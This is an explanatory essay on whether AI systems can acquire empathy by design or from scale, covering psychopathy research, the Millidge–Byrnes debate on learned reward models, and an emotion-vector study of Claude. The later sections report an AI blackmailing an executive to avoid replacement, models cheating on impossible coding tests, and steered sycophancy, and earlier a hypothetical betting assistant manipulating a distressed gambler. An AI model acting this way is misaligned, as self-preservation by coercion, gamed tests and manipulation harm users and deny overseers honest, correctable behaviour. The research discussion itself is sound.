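# Building empathy into machine learning models or expecting it to emerge from scale

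## What would it mean for a machine to have empathy?

Artificial empathy is the effort to give computer systems some of the capacities that we call empathy in people. Roboticists, designers and marketing researchers work on it, and companies use the word to sell customer-service chatbots and car interfaces. AI safety researchers have a narrower interest. They want to know whether a capable system could take people's welfare into account when it decides what to do. Some propose to build in concern for people's welfare, while others expect it to arise in large models through learning alone.

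At two in the morning, a man tells a hypothetical assistant on a betting site that he has lost the month's rent and cannot face telling his wife. The assistant correctly replies that he sounds frightened and ashamed, and that he must feel very alone. It then offers him a bonus to keep playing, because its operator trained it to keep customers on the site, and customers who feel understood stay longer. Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, warn more generally that a system can meet some definitions of empathy while it serves its maker, and that its skill at reading people can then help it push them to gamble money they can't afford to lose.

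The assistant has *cognitive empathy*, the ability to work out what another agent feels, wants or believes, whether or not one cares about it. It lacks *affective empathy*, in which another's state changes one's own state or motivation, so that the other's distress counts as bad for oneself. It also fails to show *prosocial behaviour*, which is action that benefits others, whatever its cause.

A machine doesn't need to feel anything to have empathy in this sense. If a person's distress shifts a program's choices toward ending that distress, the program's motivation has changed in the relevant way. Psychologists often separate sharing a feeling from being concerned for the person who has it. Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, distinguish empathic concern, directed at the other person, from personal distress, directed at oneself, and note that the two relate differently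 to helping. An agent that finds your pain unpleasant can relieve it or leave the room, so affective empathy doesn't guarantee prosocial behaviour. Helping isn't proof of affective empathy either, since a taxi driver who gets a stranger to hospital may be thinking only of the fare.

### Reading distress without sharing it

The main evidence that people can understand others' feelings without caring about them comes from psychopathy, a pattern of callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and impulsive or antisocial conduct. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) summarises the standard view that psychopathic people lack affective empathy but have normal cognitive empathy. That would explain how they can charm and manipulate people whose feelings do not affect them.

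*Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) measured caring and understanding separately in 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Some had psychopathic tendencies, some had autism, some had conduct problems without psychopathic tendencies, and the rest were a comparison group. To measure caring, the researchers gave the boys short stories in which they themselves hurt another child, and asked how much they would care about the outcome. When the aggression was a way to get something, boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less about the victim's feelings than comparison boys did. To measure understanding, the researchers told a story about a boy who hides some chocolate from a girl, and asked where each child thinks the chocolate is or will look for it. Every boy with psychopathic tendencies scored the full 14 out of 14. The autistic boys averaged 13.2, but their reported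 concern for victims was similar to the comparison group's.

The evidence for this double dissociation is weaker than it looks. Nearly everyone did well on the chocolate story, so it was unlikely to reveal a modest deficit. On a harder task, in which boys described the intentions of animated triangles, the psychopathic group averaged 12.26 and the comparison group 13.75. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 21 boys in one group and 31 in the other, the study could easily have missed a real one.

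Larger samples suggest a difference of degree. Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, gave prisoners a questionnaire on perspective taking and empathic concern. Men with high psychopathy scored lower on both, but when the researchers controlled each scale for the other, only the gap in empathic concern remained. Shukla and Upadhyay pooled 14 studies of the Dark Triad (psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism) in 5,328 non-clinical volunteers. Psychopathy correlated at -0.347 with affective empathy and at -0.229 with cognitive empathy. The gap was wider for Machiavellianism, at -0.291 and -0.089. Results for psychopathy and cognitive empathy varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a strong negative relation to a weak positive one.

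Much of this evidence comes from questionnaires. The perspective-taking scale in the prison study measures a habit of adopting other people's viewpoints, and a person may have the skill but seldom use it. Performance tests measure the skill more directly. In *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, prisoners judged emotions from pictures of eyes, and their scores had almost no relation to their psychopathy scores (a correlation of 0.087). *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes a brain-imaging experiment by Meffert and colleagues that also suggests people can have a capacity for empathy without using it. Adults with psychopathy watched clips of a hand being hurt. When they simply watched, their brain responses did not significantly overlap with their responses to their own pain. When the experimenters told them to imagine what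 the person felt, the overlap resembled that of the controls.

*Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* (Larsen, McLaren and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 studies of people whom assessors had rated on the standard psychopathy checklist. According to *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, the review found no consistent or replicable empathy deficit. The popular picture of the psychopath as someone who reads minds perfectly but feels nothing for anyone therefore goes beyond the data. Cognitive and affective empathy can still be distinguished, and in most of the pooled data, affective empathy is more closely tied to callous traits.

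Cognitive empathy without concern for others is easier to demonstrate in machines than in people, because engineers have already built systems that have it. Schaich Borg and Read describe systems that take a video feed of a face, classify the emotion and select a response. Such a system has some cognitive empathy but no concern for the person. Jones and colleagues warn that teaching emotion recognition to boys who don't care about others may only make them better manipulators, and this warning applies to machines too.

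### What "empathic AI" names

Schaich Borg and Read argue that developers should ask which capabilities a given product needs instead of looking for the one true definition of empathy. They list 17 capabilities, which range from knowing what a person believes to having feelings of one's own, and apply the list to three medical uses. A system that answers patients' questions online strictly needs four: modeling the patient's situation, acting appropriately, communicating its understanding and having the intended effect. An assistant that helps a disoriented patient find the way home needs nine, including accurate knowledge of what the patient can see and hear. A care provider, whose patients must feel that someone truly cares about them, needs 14, including conscious feelings directed at the patient's welfare. Schaich Borg and Read say nobody knows how to build this last kind of system, or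 whether anybody ever will.

Their list also shows where imitating empathy is enough. ChatGPT told one person that it was sorry to hear about the bleach in their eye, and people responded well to replies of this sort. Such phrases are enough for the answering system, but not for a care provider as Schaich Borg and Read define it.

Other fields use the word differently again. Some researchers on self-driving cars call a vehicle empathic if it infers what other drivers expect it to do. Zhu and Luo (2023), in *Toward Artificial Empathy for Human-Centered Design*, want a tool that helps designers discover what customers need and expresses insights rather than emotions. In one hospitality experiment, researchers had an AI system apologise with the words "Sorry, I know you must think I am stupid", hoping customers would forgive its mistakes. All of these systems could be sold as empathic AI, although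 none of them needs affective empathy.

Empathy is hard to test for in a machine. In the Sally-Anne test, a standard measure of cognitive empathy, the subject predicts where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. A system can pass without representing anyone's feelings. Tests of affective empathy in humans often rely on self-report, and Schaich Borg and Read point out that it is unclear what a self-report from an AI system would mean. A language model can write that it cares because people write such sentences. Better evidence comes from what a system does when helping someone requires it to give something up, and from how its internal state changes when someone else is in trouble.

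### The machine learning involved

Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks, which contain many adjustable numbers that training changes to improve the network's outputs. As a network processes an input, it produces more numbers, called activations. An *internal representation* is a pattern of activations that encodes what the network is processing. Researchers can compare these patterns directly to check, for example, whether a network encodes a threat to itself in much the same way as a threat to someone else.

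In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and a rule called the *reward function* scores its situation or actions. A household robot might gain a point for every hour its battery stays charged and lose ten for a fall. If the rule has no term for the people in the house, their welfare affects the score only indirectly, for example when an injured owner stops charging the robot.

An agent that plans ahead must judge situations it has never been in. It can do this with a *learned reward model*, which is trained to predict reward. A robot that has fallen down stone stairs may predict a low reward at the top of wooden stairs it has never fallen down. It might also predict a low reward when it sees another robot about to fall, because the two situations look alike, even though its designers never told it to.

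A language model begins as a text predictor, trained to guess the next piece of text in a vast body of mostly human writing. *Post-training* is all the training that turns this predictor into an assistant. It includes reinforcement learning and *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or with an added objective. Zhu and Luo mention one group that fine-tuned one of OpenAI's GPT language models to produce empathic replies. Such fine-tuning changes what the model writes, but that does not show whether it also changes anything in the model that deserves to be called concern.

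*Scale* means the size of a model and the amount of data and computation used to train it. A new generation of models is usually trained with new methods as well as at greater scale. If the newer model turns out kinder, we can't tell from the comparison alone whether scale or the new methods were responsible.

Many experiments on cooperation use a *social dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the first player's points first.

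| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose you are the first player. If the other player cooperates, defecting gives you 5 points instead of 3, and if the other defects, it gives you 1 instead of 0. Defecting scores more either way. The other player can reason the same way, so two selfish players end with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

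In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, cognitive empathy gives a player no reason to cooperate, because defection is the better choice even if you can predict the other player's move perfectly. That changes if you value the other's points as much as your own. Cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 6 to you and defecting 5, while against a defector, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 2. But if you value the other's points only half as much as your own, exploiting a cooperator still wins, by 5 to 4.5. If the game repeats, an entirely selfish player may also cooperate, because a defection today can bring retaliation tomorrow. Cooperation in a repeated game is therefore prosocial behaviour, but weak evidence of the player's motives.

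### The dispute

Those who want an explicit structure argue that a system trained to predict people will learn what hurts them, but that nothing in this task gives it a reason to avoid hurting them. *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio, 2021) states that "All machines by default are psychopaths." Gonier and colleagues hold that moral decisions require empathy and that engineers should model it on the way human brains produce it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes likewise doubts that a learning agent would come to care about people unless its designers gave it the right innate drives. Proposed structures include a reward term for another's welfare; a built-in drive to care, which the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun have advocated in different forms; and training for self-other overlap, which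 makes a model's internal representations of itself and of others more alike. There is also an engineering argument. Schaich Borg and Read observe that in systems for narrow tasks each capability takes substantial investment, so developers are less likely to end up with one they did not set out to build.

The opposing camp thinks that a machine may acquire concern for others from general learning, or from human text, without a special mechanism. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that a learned reward model could extend an agent's aversion to its own pain to the pain of others because the two resemble each other. People's writing is also full of comfort, guilt, loyalty and reproach, and a language model that predicts such writing well must learn a good deal about how concern works. Post-training can then favour the considerate patterns over the cruel ones. As a precedent for capacities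 that nobody designed, Zhu and Luo in 2023 cited a finding that the ability to attribute beliefs to others had emerged in GPT models, though that is cognitive empathy and leaves open whether the models care. Supporters can add that a hand-written structure inherits its designers' oversights, since somebody must decide whose welfare enters the reward and how to measure it. Concern learned from millions of examples might cover cases nobody thought to list.

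Whether empathy is built into a model or emerges from training, someone may be able to remove it. An operator who controls a reward function can delete the term for other people's welfare, or reverse its sign so that the model is rewarded for their suffering. Concern learned from text is no safer, because it is stored in the same parameters that fine-tuning changes. Reversing a method that makes a model kinder may also make the model crueller.

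Answering one of these empirical questions doesn't settle the others. A model might develop concern without being designed to, then lose it after a little further training. A built-in drive might work as intended in the situations its designers tested but misfire in others. The answer could also depend on the sense of empathy. Large models might acquire cognitive empathy from text without special help, but need deliberate training before another's distress changes what they choose to do.

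## Would a learning agent come to care about others without being designed to?

Beren Millidge thinks a purely selfish learning agent could come to be bothered by other people's pain because of a mistake in its learned reward model. Steven Byrnes agrees that an agent might make this mistake, but expects the agent's own experience to correct it almost at once. They disagree about how learning works, and neither ran an experiment. If Millidge is right, ordinary reinforcement learning could produce some affective empathy without anyone designing for it.

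### Why an agent has to guess its rewards

Millidge laid the groundwork in *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), which argues against a common picture of advanced AI as a planner built around a fixed goal. Such a planner predicts many possible futures, scores each with a built-in function and carries out the plan that scores highest. Millidge calls this function a utility oracle, and it must be able to score any possible future. Programmers can supply one for a game like chess because the rules define winning. Even in such games, a program needs a way to judge mid-game positions, and AlphaGo, which plays Go, used a neural network that had learned to estimate how good they were.

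Millidge thinks nobody can write down the oracle, or scoring function, outside games. He imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If its scoring function counts the paperclips it can see, the machine loses points whenever it looks away, so it will stare at paperclips instead of making more. If the function instead uses the machine's internal picture of the world, the programmers must know in advance how a future superintelligence will represent a paperclip, and the function may break when the machine revises its picture. Millidge admits that this is not a proof, but he concludes that real agents will have to learn their scoring from examples, and that what they learn can generalise wrongly.

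### How concern could spill over

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) applies this conclusion to other people's pain. Millidge begins with the brain, which receives sparse reward and punishment signals from things like food and injury but represents the world in much more detail. An animal can't experience every situation it can represent, so it has to extrapolate, like the robot at the top of the wooden stairs. Its reward model predicts similar rewards for situations with similar internal representations.

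An agent's *world model* is the part that learns to predict its surroundings, and a good one is compact. It would be wasteful to keep unrelated concepts for "I burn my hand" and "you burn your hand", and likewise for falling, choking and everything else that can happen to a body. Millidge thinks a world model that completely separated self and other would need at least twice the storage and twice the data. He therefore expects a learning agent to represent pain in much the same way whoever is suffering it. He gives a similar explanation for mirror neurons, which respond to an action whoever performs it.

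Now the agent sees you burn your hand. Its reward model has learned to associate a very similar pattern with something bad, so it predicts a bad outcome. This is strictly an error, because your burn doesn't lower the agent's own reward. But the agent chooses plans by their predicted reward, so it will give a lower score to any plan in which you get burned. Millidge calls this "proto-empathy", and it counts as affective empathy. He treats cognitive empathy as separate and easier. Any capable world model will learn to track what people think and feel, because doing so improves its predictions, and a planner with a utility oracle could do this perfectly without caring about anybody.

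A commenter on Millidge's post objected that an agent might have a prediction of immediate reward without being motivated by it. The commenter thought the argument applied better to the *value function*, a learned estimate of long-run reward, which guides choice more directly. The spillover would work the same way in both cases.

Millidge predicts from the theory that empathy should come in degrees and be stronger toward beings that resemble the agent. People do empathise more with members of their own group, and more with species that are close to us in evolution. Empathy should also be common among mammals and birds, whose brains have the right architecture. He cites experiments in which rats that watched another rat receive painful shocks became more sensitive to pain themselves, and others in which rats would not pull a lever for food if doing so shocked another rat.

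These findings fit the theory, but they don't favour it over its main rival. If animals evolved a special mechanism for helping relatives and allies, we would also expect empathy to be widespread in social animals and strongest toward those most like themselves.

Millidge's prediction about capacity matters most for large models. More powerful reward models and world models generalise better, so they may produce a wider empathy. He adds that larger models may also make finer distinctions, which is a bigger problem for his theory than he acknowledges. A model that can recognise what your pain and mine have in common can presumably also tell whose pain is whose. We can't tell from the theory alone which effect will be stronger as models grow.

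It is also unclear how closely an AI system's representation of itself would resemble its representation of us. Millidge is hopeful because such systems learn from human text and in environments that people made, but he concedes that a program running in a data centre has a very different existence from a creature with one small body. A commenter worried that an AI system would share none of our physiology, and so would have reason to model itself and humans separately. Another pointed out that a system might copy our desires instead of wanting us to satisfy them. If I model your fondness for chocolate with the machinery I use for my own wants, I may end up wanting chocolate for myself and competing with you for it.

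### Tofu and feta

Byrnes first replied in the comments on Millidge's post. His example was an agent that gets reward only when it eats chocolate. Early on, it might predict a reward when it sees someone else eating chocolate. But no reward follows, so its reward model learns to stop predicting one in that situation. He expanded the objection a year later in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024).

Adults form separate opinions of tofu and feta, even though both are foods, look alike, and can be picked up with a fork. By Millidge's reasoning, liking tofu should lead them to like feta too. Byrnes then compares "me eating tofu" with "my friend Ahmed eating tofu". These also have something in common, but I taste the tofu and fill up only when I'm the one eating it. A world model must tell these situations apart to be useful, since I should chew in only one of them. Once it does, the reward model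 can learn from experience to value one and ignore the other. Byrnes says the same applies to my being comfortable and Ahmed's being comfortable.

He grants that some spillover will occur at first. A child who loves tofu may like the look of feta until the first bite, or until someone explains that it's a different food. A baby who likes being hugged may be briefly pleased to see another person hugged. He expects such feelings to last less than five minutes.

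The overlap in representation can last much longer. When I think about Ahmed being happy, I probably use some of the same neurons as when I am happy myself, and Byrnes expects this sharing to persist because it helps me understand Ahmed. He calls this "empathetic simulation" and stresses that it can accompany any motive or none; a torturer, for example, may be very good at it. So Byrnes accepts that cognitive empathy arises by default, and denies only that it brings a lasting motive to help.

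### The disagreement in two numbers

A very small reward model shows where the two part ways. It is an illustration, and neither author trained it. The model has two features. The first, with weight *a*, is present whenever anyone is in pain. The second, with weight *b*, is present only when the pain is the agent's own. To predict a reward, the model adds up the weights of the features that are present:

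- predicted reward for the agent's own pain = *a* + *b*
- predicted reward for another's pain = *a*

Suppose the agent's own pain brings a reward of -10, and the agent has so far met only its own pain. The weights *a* and *b* both start at zero. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight in proportion to its share in the error. Both features are present every time, so the weights get the same adjustments and stay equal. Training stops when they add up to -10, so *a* = *b* = -5. The first time this agent sees somebody else in pain, it will predict a reward of -5, even though it has never been penalized for another's pain.

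The agent then learns that another's pain actually brings it a reward of 0. The weights must now satisfy both *a* + *b* = -10 and *a* = 0, and the only solution is *a* = 0 and *b* = -10.

| Stage of training | *a* | *b* | Predicted reward, own pain | Predicted reward, another's pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any experience | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After own pain only | -5 | -5 | -10 | -5 |
| After own pain and others' pain | 0 | -10 | -10 | 0 |

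Millidge's theory describes the second stage, and Byrnes's reply describes the third. The learning rate determines how long the second stage lasts. If the agent corrects a tenth of the remaining error each time it sees another in pain, its prediction goes from -5 to about -2.4 after seven sightings in a row.

The -5 also depends on the choice of features. A model with separate features for "my pain" and "your pain" would have predicted 0 for your pain from the start. If the model had only a single feature for pain, it would have predicted -10 and could never have learned the difference between my pain and yours. Millidge's argument about compact world models is a reason to expect shared features, and Byrnes's argument about tofu is a reason to expect that the features also mark whose pain it is.

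### Replies to Byrnes

Millidge conceded a good deal when Byrnes challenged him. He agreed that people lose empathy through repeated exposure, and took this as evidence that the correction Byrnes described happens. Byrnes was less sure that this loss was simply a case of failed prediction, and suspected that people who find empathy unpleasant learn to direct their attention elsewhere. Millidge also agreed with other commenters that strong optimisation would remove the effect. He now presented the spillover as a "natural hook" that designers could use for further training. This is a much weaker claim than that empathy emerges by default, and is closer to a proposal for building it in.

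To explain why adults still have empathy, Millidge suggested that the brain intercepts the error signal. Another region might check whether the person in pain is a friend or an enemy and then supply a real reward or punishment, which would produce sympathy for a friend and schadenfreude toward an enemy. Byrnes does not object to such a mechanism, but he wanted to know how the region tells friend from enemy. He regards circuits of this sort as the specific evolved machinery that Millidge had set out to do without.

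Millidge also cites some evidence that learning can suppress an empathic response without erasing it. In a brain-imaging study of Israeli-Jewish and Palestinian-Arab adolescents, both groups showed an early burst of empathy toward both sides, after which the response to the other side fell and the response to their own side rose. The two-number model can't reproduce this because it has no way to offset a response to other people's pain. If it is given a third feature, present only when the pain is someone else's, gradient descent on the same experiences settles at about -3.3 for pain in general, -6.7 for one's own and +3.3 for other people's. The model still predicts 0 for another's pain, but only because the third weight cancels a general aversion to pain. A designer might find it easier to uncover that aversion than to create one. However, the brain study doesn't establish where the early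 burst comes from, and an innate mechanism could produce it as easily as a spillover could.

#### Simulating other people

Jan Kulveit suggested a different way empathy could arise in the comments on Byrnes's post. Other people are the most important part of our environment and very hard to predict, but each of us has a human brain, which is extremely good at simulating other humans. The easiest way for me to guess what you will do is to imagine myself in your situation, and this sets off some of the feelings I would have in your place.

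Byrnes accepts that a learning agent would simulate other people's feelings but doubts that it would therefore share them. In an example a commenter helped him with, a player who has been losing a strategy game turns it around at the last minute, vividly imagines the opponent's dismay and chuckles. Imagining the dismay more accurately wouldn't make the player any sorrier.

A second commenter thought the tofu analogy was unfair, arguing that if it feels good to imagine picking up tofu with a fork, it should also feel good to imagine picking up feta. Byrnes answered that this depends on why it feels good. Someone who enjoys the feel of the fork sliding in has reason to expect the same from feta, but someone who picks up tofu for its taste does not, and a competent brain can tell the difference. Likewise, being punched is bad because it hurts, and Ahmed's being punched doesn't hurt me. Byrnes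 allows that a passing unpleasantness might remain, but he thinks it would be far too weak to explain why people submit to torture or radically change their lives for the sake of others.

I find no answer to this in the thread, and another comment makes matters worse for Kulveit's argument.

If simulating someone's pain is unpleasant, an agent can stop simulating it. Stopping has almost no downside for the agent when that person has no power over it, so the weakest people would be the easiest to ignore.

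#### The flinch that survives

Byrnes says he still cringes when he sees someone punched hard in the stomach. His explanation is that a needless cringe does little harm. If a flash in the corner of your eye has a 2% chance of preceding a blow, it's worth tensing your stomach every time, even though that means about fifty false alarms for each injury avoided. A sensible learning rule would therefore correct false alarms only weakly. He also rarely sees a real punch, and punches on television no longer affect him.

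A commenter on Millidge's post had already made a similar distinction. Flinching at another's injury might survive, because it does the animal no harm. But learning should remove the tendency to change plans to avoid the flinch, as the rats did when they gave up food, because the animal loses something by it. If that is right, spillover might leave an agent that still winces at people's injuries but no longer gives anything up to prevent them.

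#### When another's welfare predicts one's own

Another commenter argued that in the right environment there would be no error to correct. Among very social animals whose young can't survive alone, the welfare of others often predicts one's own. A child who keeps a parent happy is more likely to be fed. In the two-number model, suppose the agent loses 3 on average after another feels pain. The best fit is then *a* = -3 and *b* = -7, and further learning won't change these values.

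People who are kind only because it benefits them should readily stop when it no longer does. Byrnes compares this to how he didn't drive as a child, when it was illegal and dangerous, but started without a second thought once he was old enough. He thinks we recognise self-interested kindness as flattery or sucking up, and distrust it because such a person may betray us when circumstances change. A commenter replied that being nice to people is beneficial in nearly all environments, so people seldom have reason to stop expecting it to benefit them, but also granted that human brains probably have mechanisms that make kindness rewarding in itself.

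Matthew Barnett, whom Byrnes had mentioned as someone who puts more trust in self-interest, joined the discussion to explain his view. He argued that in a society with good laws and working institutions, most people learn that hurting others doesn't help them. They come to hold this as a moral principle rather than a practical one, so they don't turn on each other as soon as conditions change. Over a longer period, however, different conditions would teach them different principles. Barnett said explicitly that he was not claiming empathy develops by default.

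Byrnes objected that most useful habits never become moral principles. Wearing shoes that fit and using a bookmark are usually good ideas, but nobody feels immoral for doing otherwise. He thinks the habits that do become moral are the ones other people judge us by, and that we internalize them because we have an innate drive to follow the norms of people we admire. Barnett agreed that only some habits become principles, and suggested that they are the ones people teach us in moral terms, perhaps because a person who sincerely thinks stealing is wrong is easier to trust. Neither explanation is very reassuring about a machine, which would lack the innate drive if Byrnes is right. If Barnett is right, its good conduct would depend on an environment in which harming people doesn't benefit it, and a sufficiently powerful system might be able to change that environment.

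### What could keep the spillover alive

Byrnes's argument assumes that the agent encounters other people's pain, notices that it brings no punishment, and keeps learning. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he specifies that he means a system that learns continuously, not one that developers train once and then deploy. If any of these conditions fails, what the second row of the table describes could last.

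The agent might never have the corrective experience, though this is hard to arrange if it lives among people, since it will see plenty of misfortune that does it no harm. But an aversion to hurting people can partly preserve itself, because an agent that avoids hurting people never finds out that it could have done so without harm to itself. Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes a deliberate version of this. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become someone who craves cigarettes, and an AI system that understood its own training could also avoid experiences that would change what it wants. He notes that this works equally well for bad desires. A system that happened to enjoy deceiving people could preserve that desire in the same way.

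Developers could also stop the learning themselves. If they froze the reward model at the second row, the agent would keep predicting -5 for another's pain. Byrnes considers a blanket freeze too crude, because it assumes that good motives form first and spoil later. He doubts, for example, that a system would learn "don't be misleading" before "don't get caught being misleading". Both require it to model what another person believes, but the second is more directly linked to something the system can observe, the other person's annoyance. The agent would also become useless unless its world model kept learning, and the world model's concepts could then drift away from the ones the frozen reward model had learned to score.

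Standard methods for preventing overfitting don't help much either. One of them, weight decay, penalises large weights and so favours spreading a prediction over several features, but it doesn't single out concern for others as an error worth keeping. If we add a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights to the squared errors for the two kinds of pain in the two-number model, the best fit is about -0.8 for *a* and -8.4 for *b*. The agent keeps a little concern for others but underestimates its own pain, and a larger penalty would make both effects stronger.

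The remaining option is a deliberate constraint that blocks some corrections and allows the rest. Byrnes uses the fear of spiders to explain what this constraint must do. An animal's innate reward function can punish it for seeing a big spider, but can't directly detect a nearby spider that is out of sight. If only the learned predictions generalise from visible spiders to hidden ones, the animal closes its eyes, isn't punished, and soon learns that hidden spiders are fine. If the reward signal itself generalises, the animal is punished just for believing that a spider is near, so it stays afraid. Byrnes thinks human compassion depends on this second kind of generalisation, and he builds on that idea in his proposals for giving AI systems social drives.

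When engineers build agents that use what they know about themselves to judge how others are faring, they have generally added the motive to care separately. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), each agent observes the others' actions but only its own reward. It uses a model of its own reward to estimate theirs, which works most directly when all the agents have the same reward function. The estimates then feed into a social preference that the designers specified. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) has an agent apply its own value estimates to other agents' situations, and also adds an explicit incentive for empathy. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) found that simulated agents helped a partner only when the partner's distress affected their own well-being, not when they could only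 observe it.

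## Do language models acquire empathy from human text?

Millidge's spillover requires an agent that receives penalties itself and wrongly expects one when someone else is in pain. A language model in its first stage of training has no such penalties. Its score depends only on how well it predicts the next piece of text, whether that text is kind or cruel. Any concern for others in such a model would have to come from the people whose writing it learns to predict.

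*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) explains how a language model might acquire empathy from human text. A frustrated customer words a complaint differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a novel makes choices that a calm one wouldn't. A model that predicts such text well therefore probably represents people's emotions. Post-training then teaches it to write the part of one character, the assistant, much as a novelist writes a character. Developers can't specify how the assistant should act in every conversation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people.

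Byrnes's objection to Millidge doesn't apply to language models, because a model that predicts that a nurse will comfort a frightened patient has made no error for experience to correct. More text will only confirm the prediction. But the same training also teaches the model to predict torturers and con artists, so a lot depends on which character post-training selects.

### Style and motivation

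Language models write like people who care. *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024) reports that raters found models' replies to everyday troubles more empathic than replies from humans. But such replies can be shallow. In *MATE* (2025), people who told GPT-4o more and more about themselves complained that it agreed with everything and ignored the specifics. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models do well on tests of cognitive empathy but show weaker affective empathy than people. Even a high score for affective empathy might reflect only how a model words its replies.

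Evidence of motivation has to connect a person's trouble to a choice the model makes. Suppose a model is booking flights for a woman and reads in her email that her father has just gone into hospital. It can say sorry without giving anything up. The evidence would be stronger if the news caused a measurable change inside the model, and that change led it to stop and ask whether she still wants to travel. Researchers could test this link by removing the change and seeing whether the model went back to booking. The evidence would be stronger still if the model lost points for every minute it delayed.

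### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for internal changes of this kind in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, without using the word. They recorded the model's activations on these stories, averaged them for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral text. This left one direction in the model's activations for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

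The vectors respond to what a message means as well as to its wording. In one test, a user said he felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, especially just before the model's reply. The user was cheerful in both versions, so the vector was tracking the danger rather than the mood he expressed.

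The study also bears on the dispute between Millidge and Byrnes. The model uses nearly the same vectors for the feelings of whoever is speaking, whether that is the user, the assistant or a fictional character. For the feelings of the other person in the conversation, it uses a second set that is almost unrelated to the first. So the model reuses emotion concepts across people, as Millidge would expect, but also separates the speaker's fear from the listener's, as Byrnes would expect. The second set seems to include something of how the speaker might react to the other person's feelings, so it is a natural place to look for affective empathy.

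#### What happened when researchers changed the vectors

The researchers then used these directions as steering vectors, adding them to or subtracting them from the model's activations as it ran. To measure the effect, they first had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. With a gain of 212 points, an activity that the model had chosen over another half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time.

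Steering also changed harmful behaviour. In one test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played a company's AI assistant. The assistant learned from emails that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs.

| Change to the model's activations | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
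| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% |

Adding either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, so unpleasant emotions don't always make the model behave worse. Subtracting nervousness increased blackmail, and the model then showed few moral reservations.

The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time when they subtracted desperation and about 70% when they added it. In one run with added desperation, the model cheated even though its written reasoning looked composed throughout, so a developer who read only the text would have missed the influence.

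These results show that emotion vectors affect what the model does as well as how it sounds. But in the blackmail and programming tests, the assistant itself was in trouble. A model that blackmails people when it represents itself as desperate has something that works like self-concern, but this doesn't show that another person's desperation would lead it to help.

One test conversation comes closer. A user wanted to increase engagement among young, lower-income players of a mobile game who were already spending heavily on its chance-based features. The "angry" vector stayed active while the model reasoned about the harm to these players, and the model refused, as one would want the betting-site assistant to do. However, the example doesn't show that the vector caused the refusal. To test that, the researchers would have to subtract the vector and see whether the model still refused.

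*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) doubts that these representations function as emotions. In animals, an emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's vectors alter its output without that wider reorganisation. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no lasting emotional state. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The model can still use earlier parts of the conversation, so it may not need a lasting state to respond consistently. Sofroniew and colleagues take no position on whether the model feels anything.

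#### How much came from human text

The researchers compared the finished model with its base model, the version before post-training, to see what post-training had added. Emotion activations were broadly similar in both. When a user said they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI understood them, the "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both models. Post-training made gloomy and reflective emotions more active, and exuberant and spiteful ones less so. The finished model's reply to the user also expressed concern more bluntly. The two models' preferences among activities were much the same, except that the finished model had a weaker preference for harmful ones.

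This fits the idea that models learn about caring characters from text, and that post-training adjusts what they have already learned. But the base model wasn't trained only on people writing about people. In one reply it called itself an AI assistant created by Anthropic, so its training text must have included material about AI assistants, and perhaps some of their replies.

### The cost of warmth

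Adding a "loving" vector to Claude can make it less helpful. One user claimed to have painted disasters before they happened and was now afraid to paint. Claude normally explained why coincidences can look like predictions and suggested a way to test the claim. With the "loving" vector added, it told the user not to fear their gift. Adding vectors for happiness, love or calm made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with users when it should have corrected them. Subtracting these vectors made it less sycophantic but harsher.

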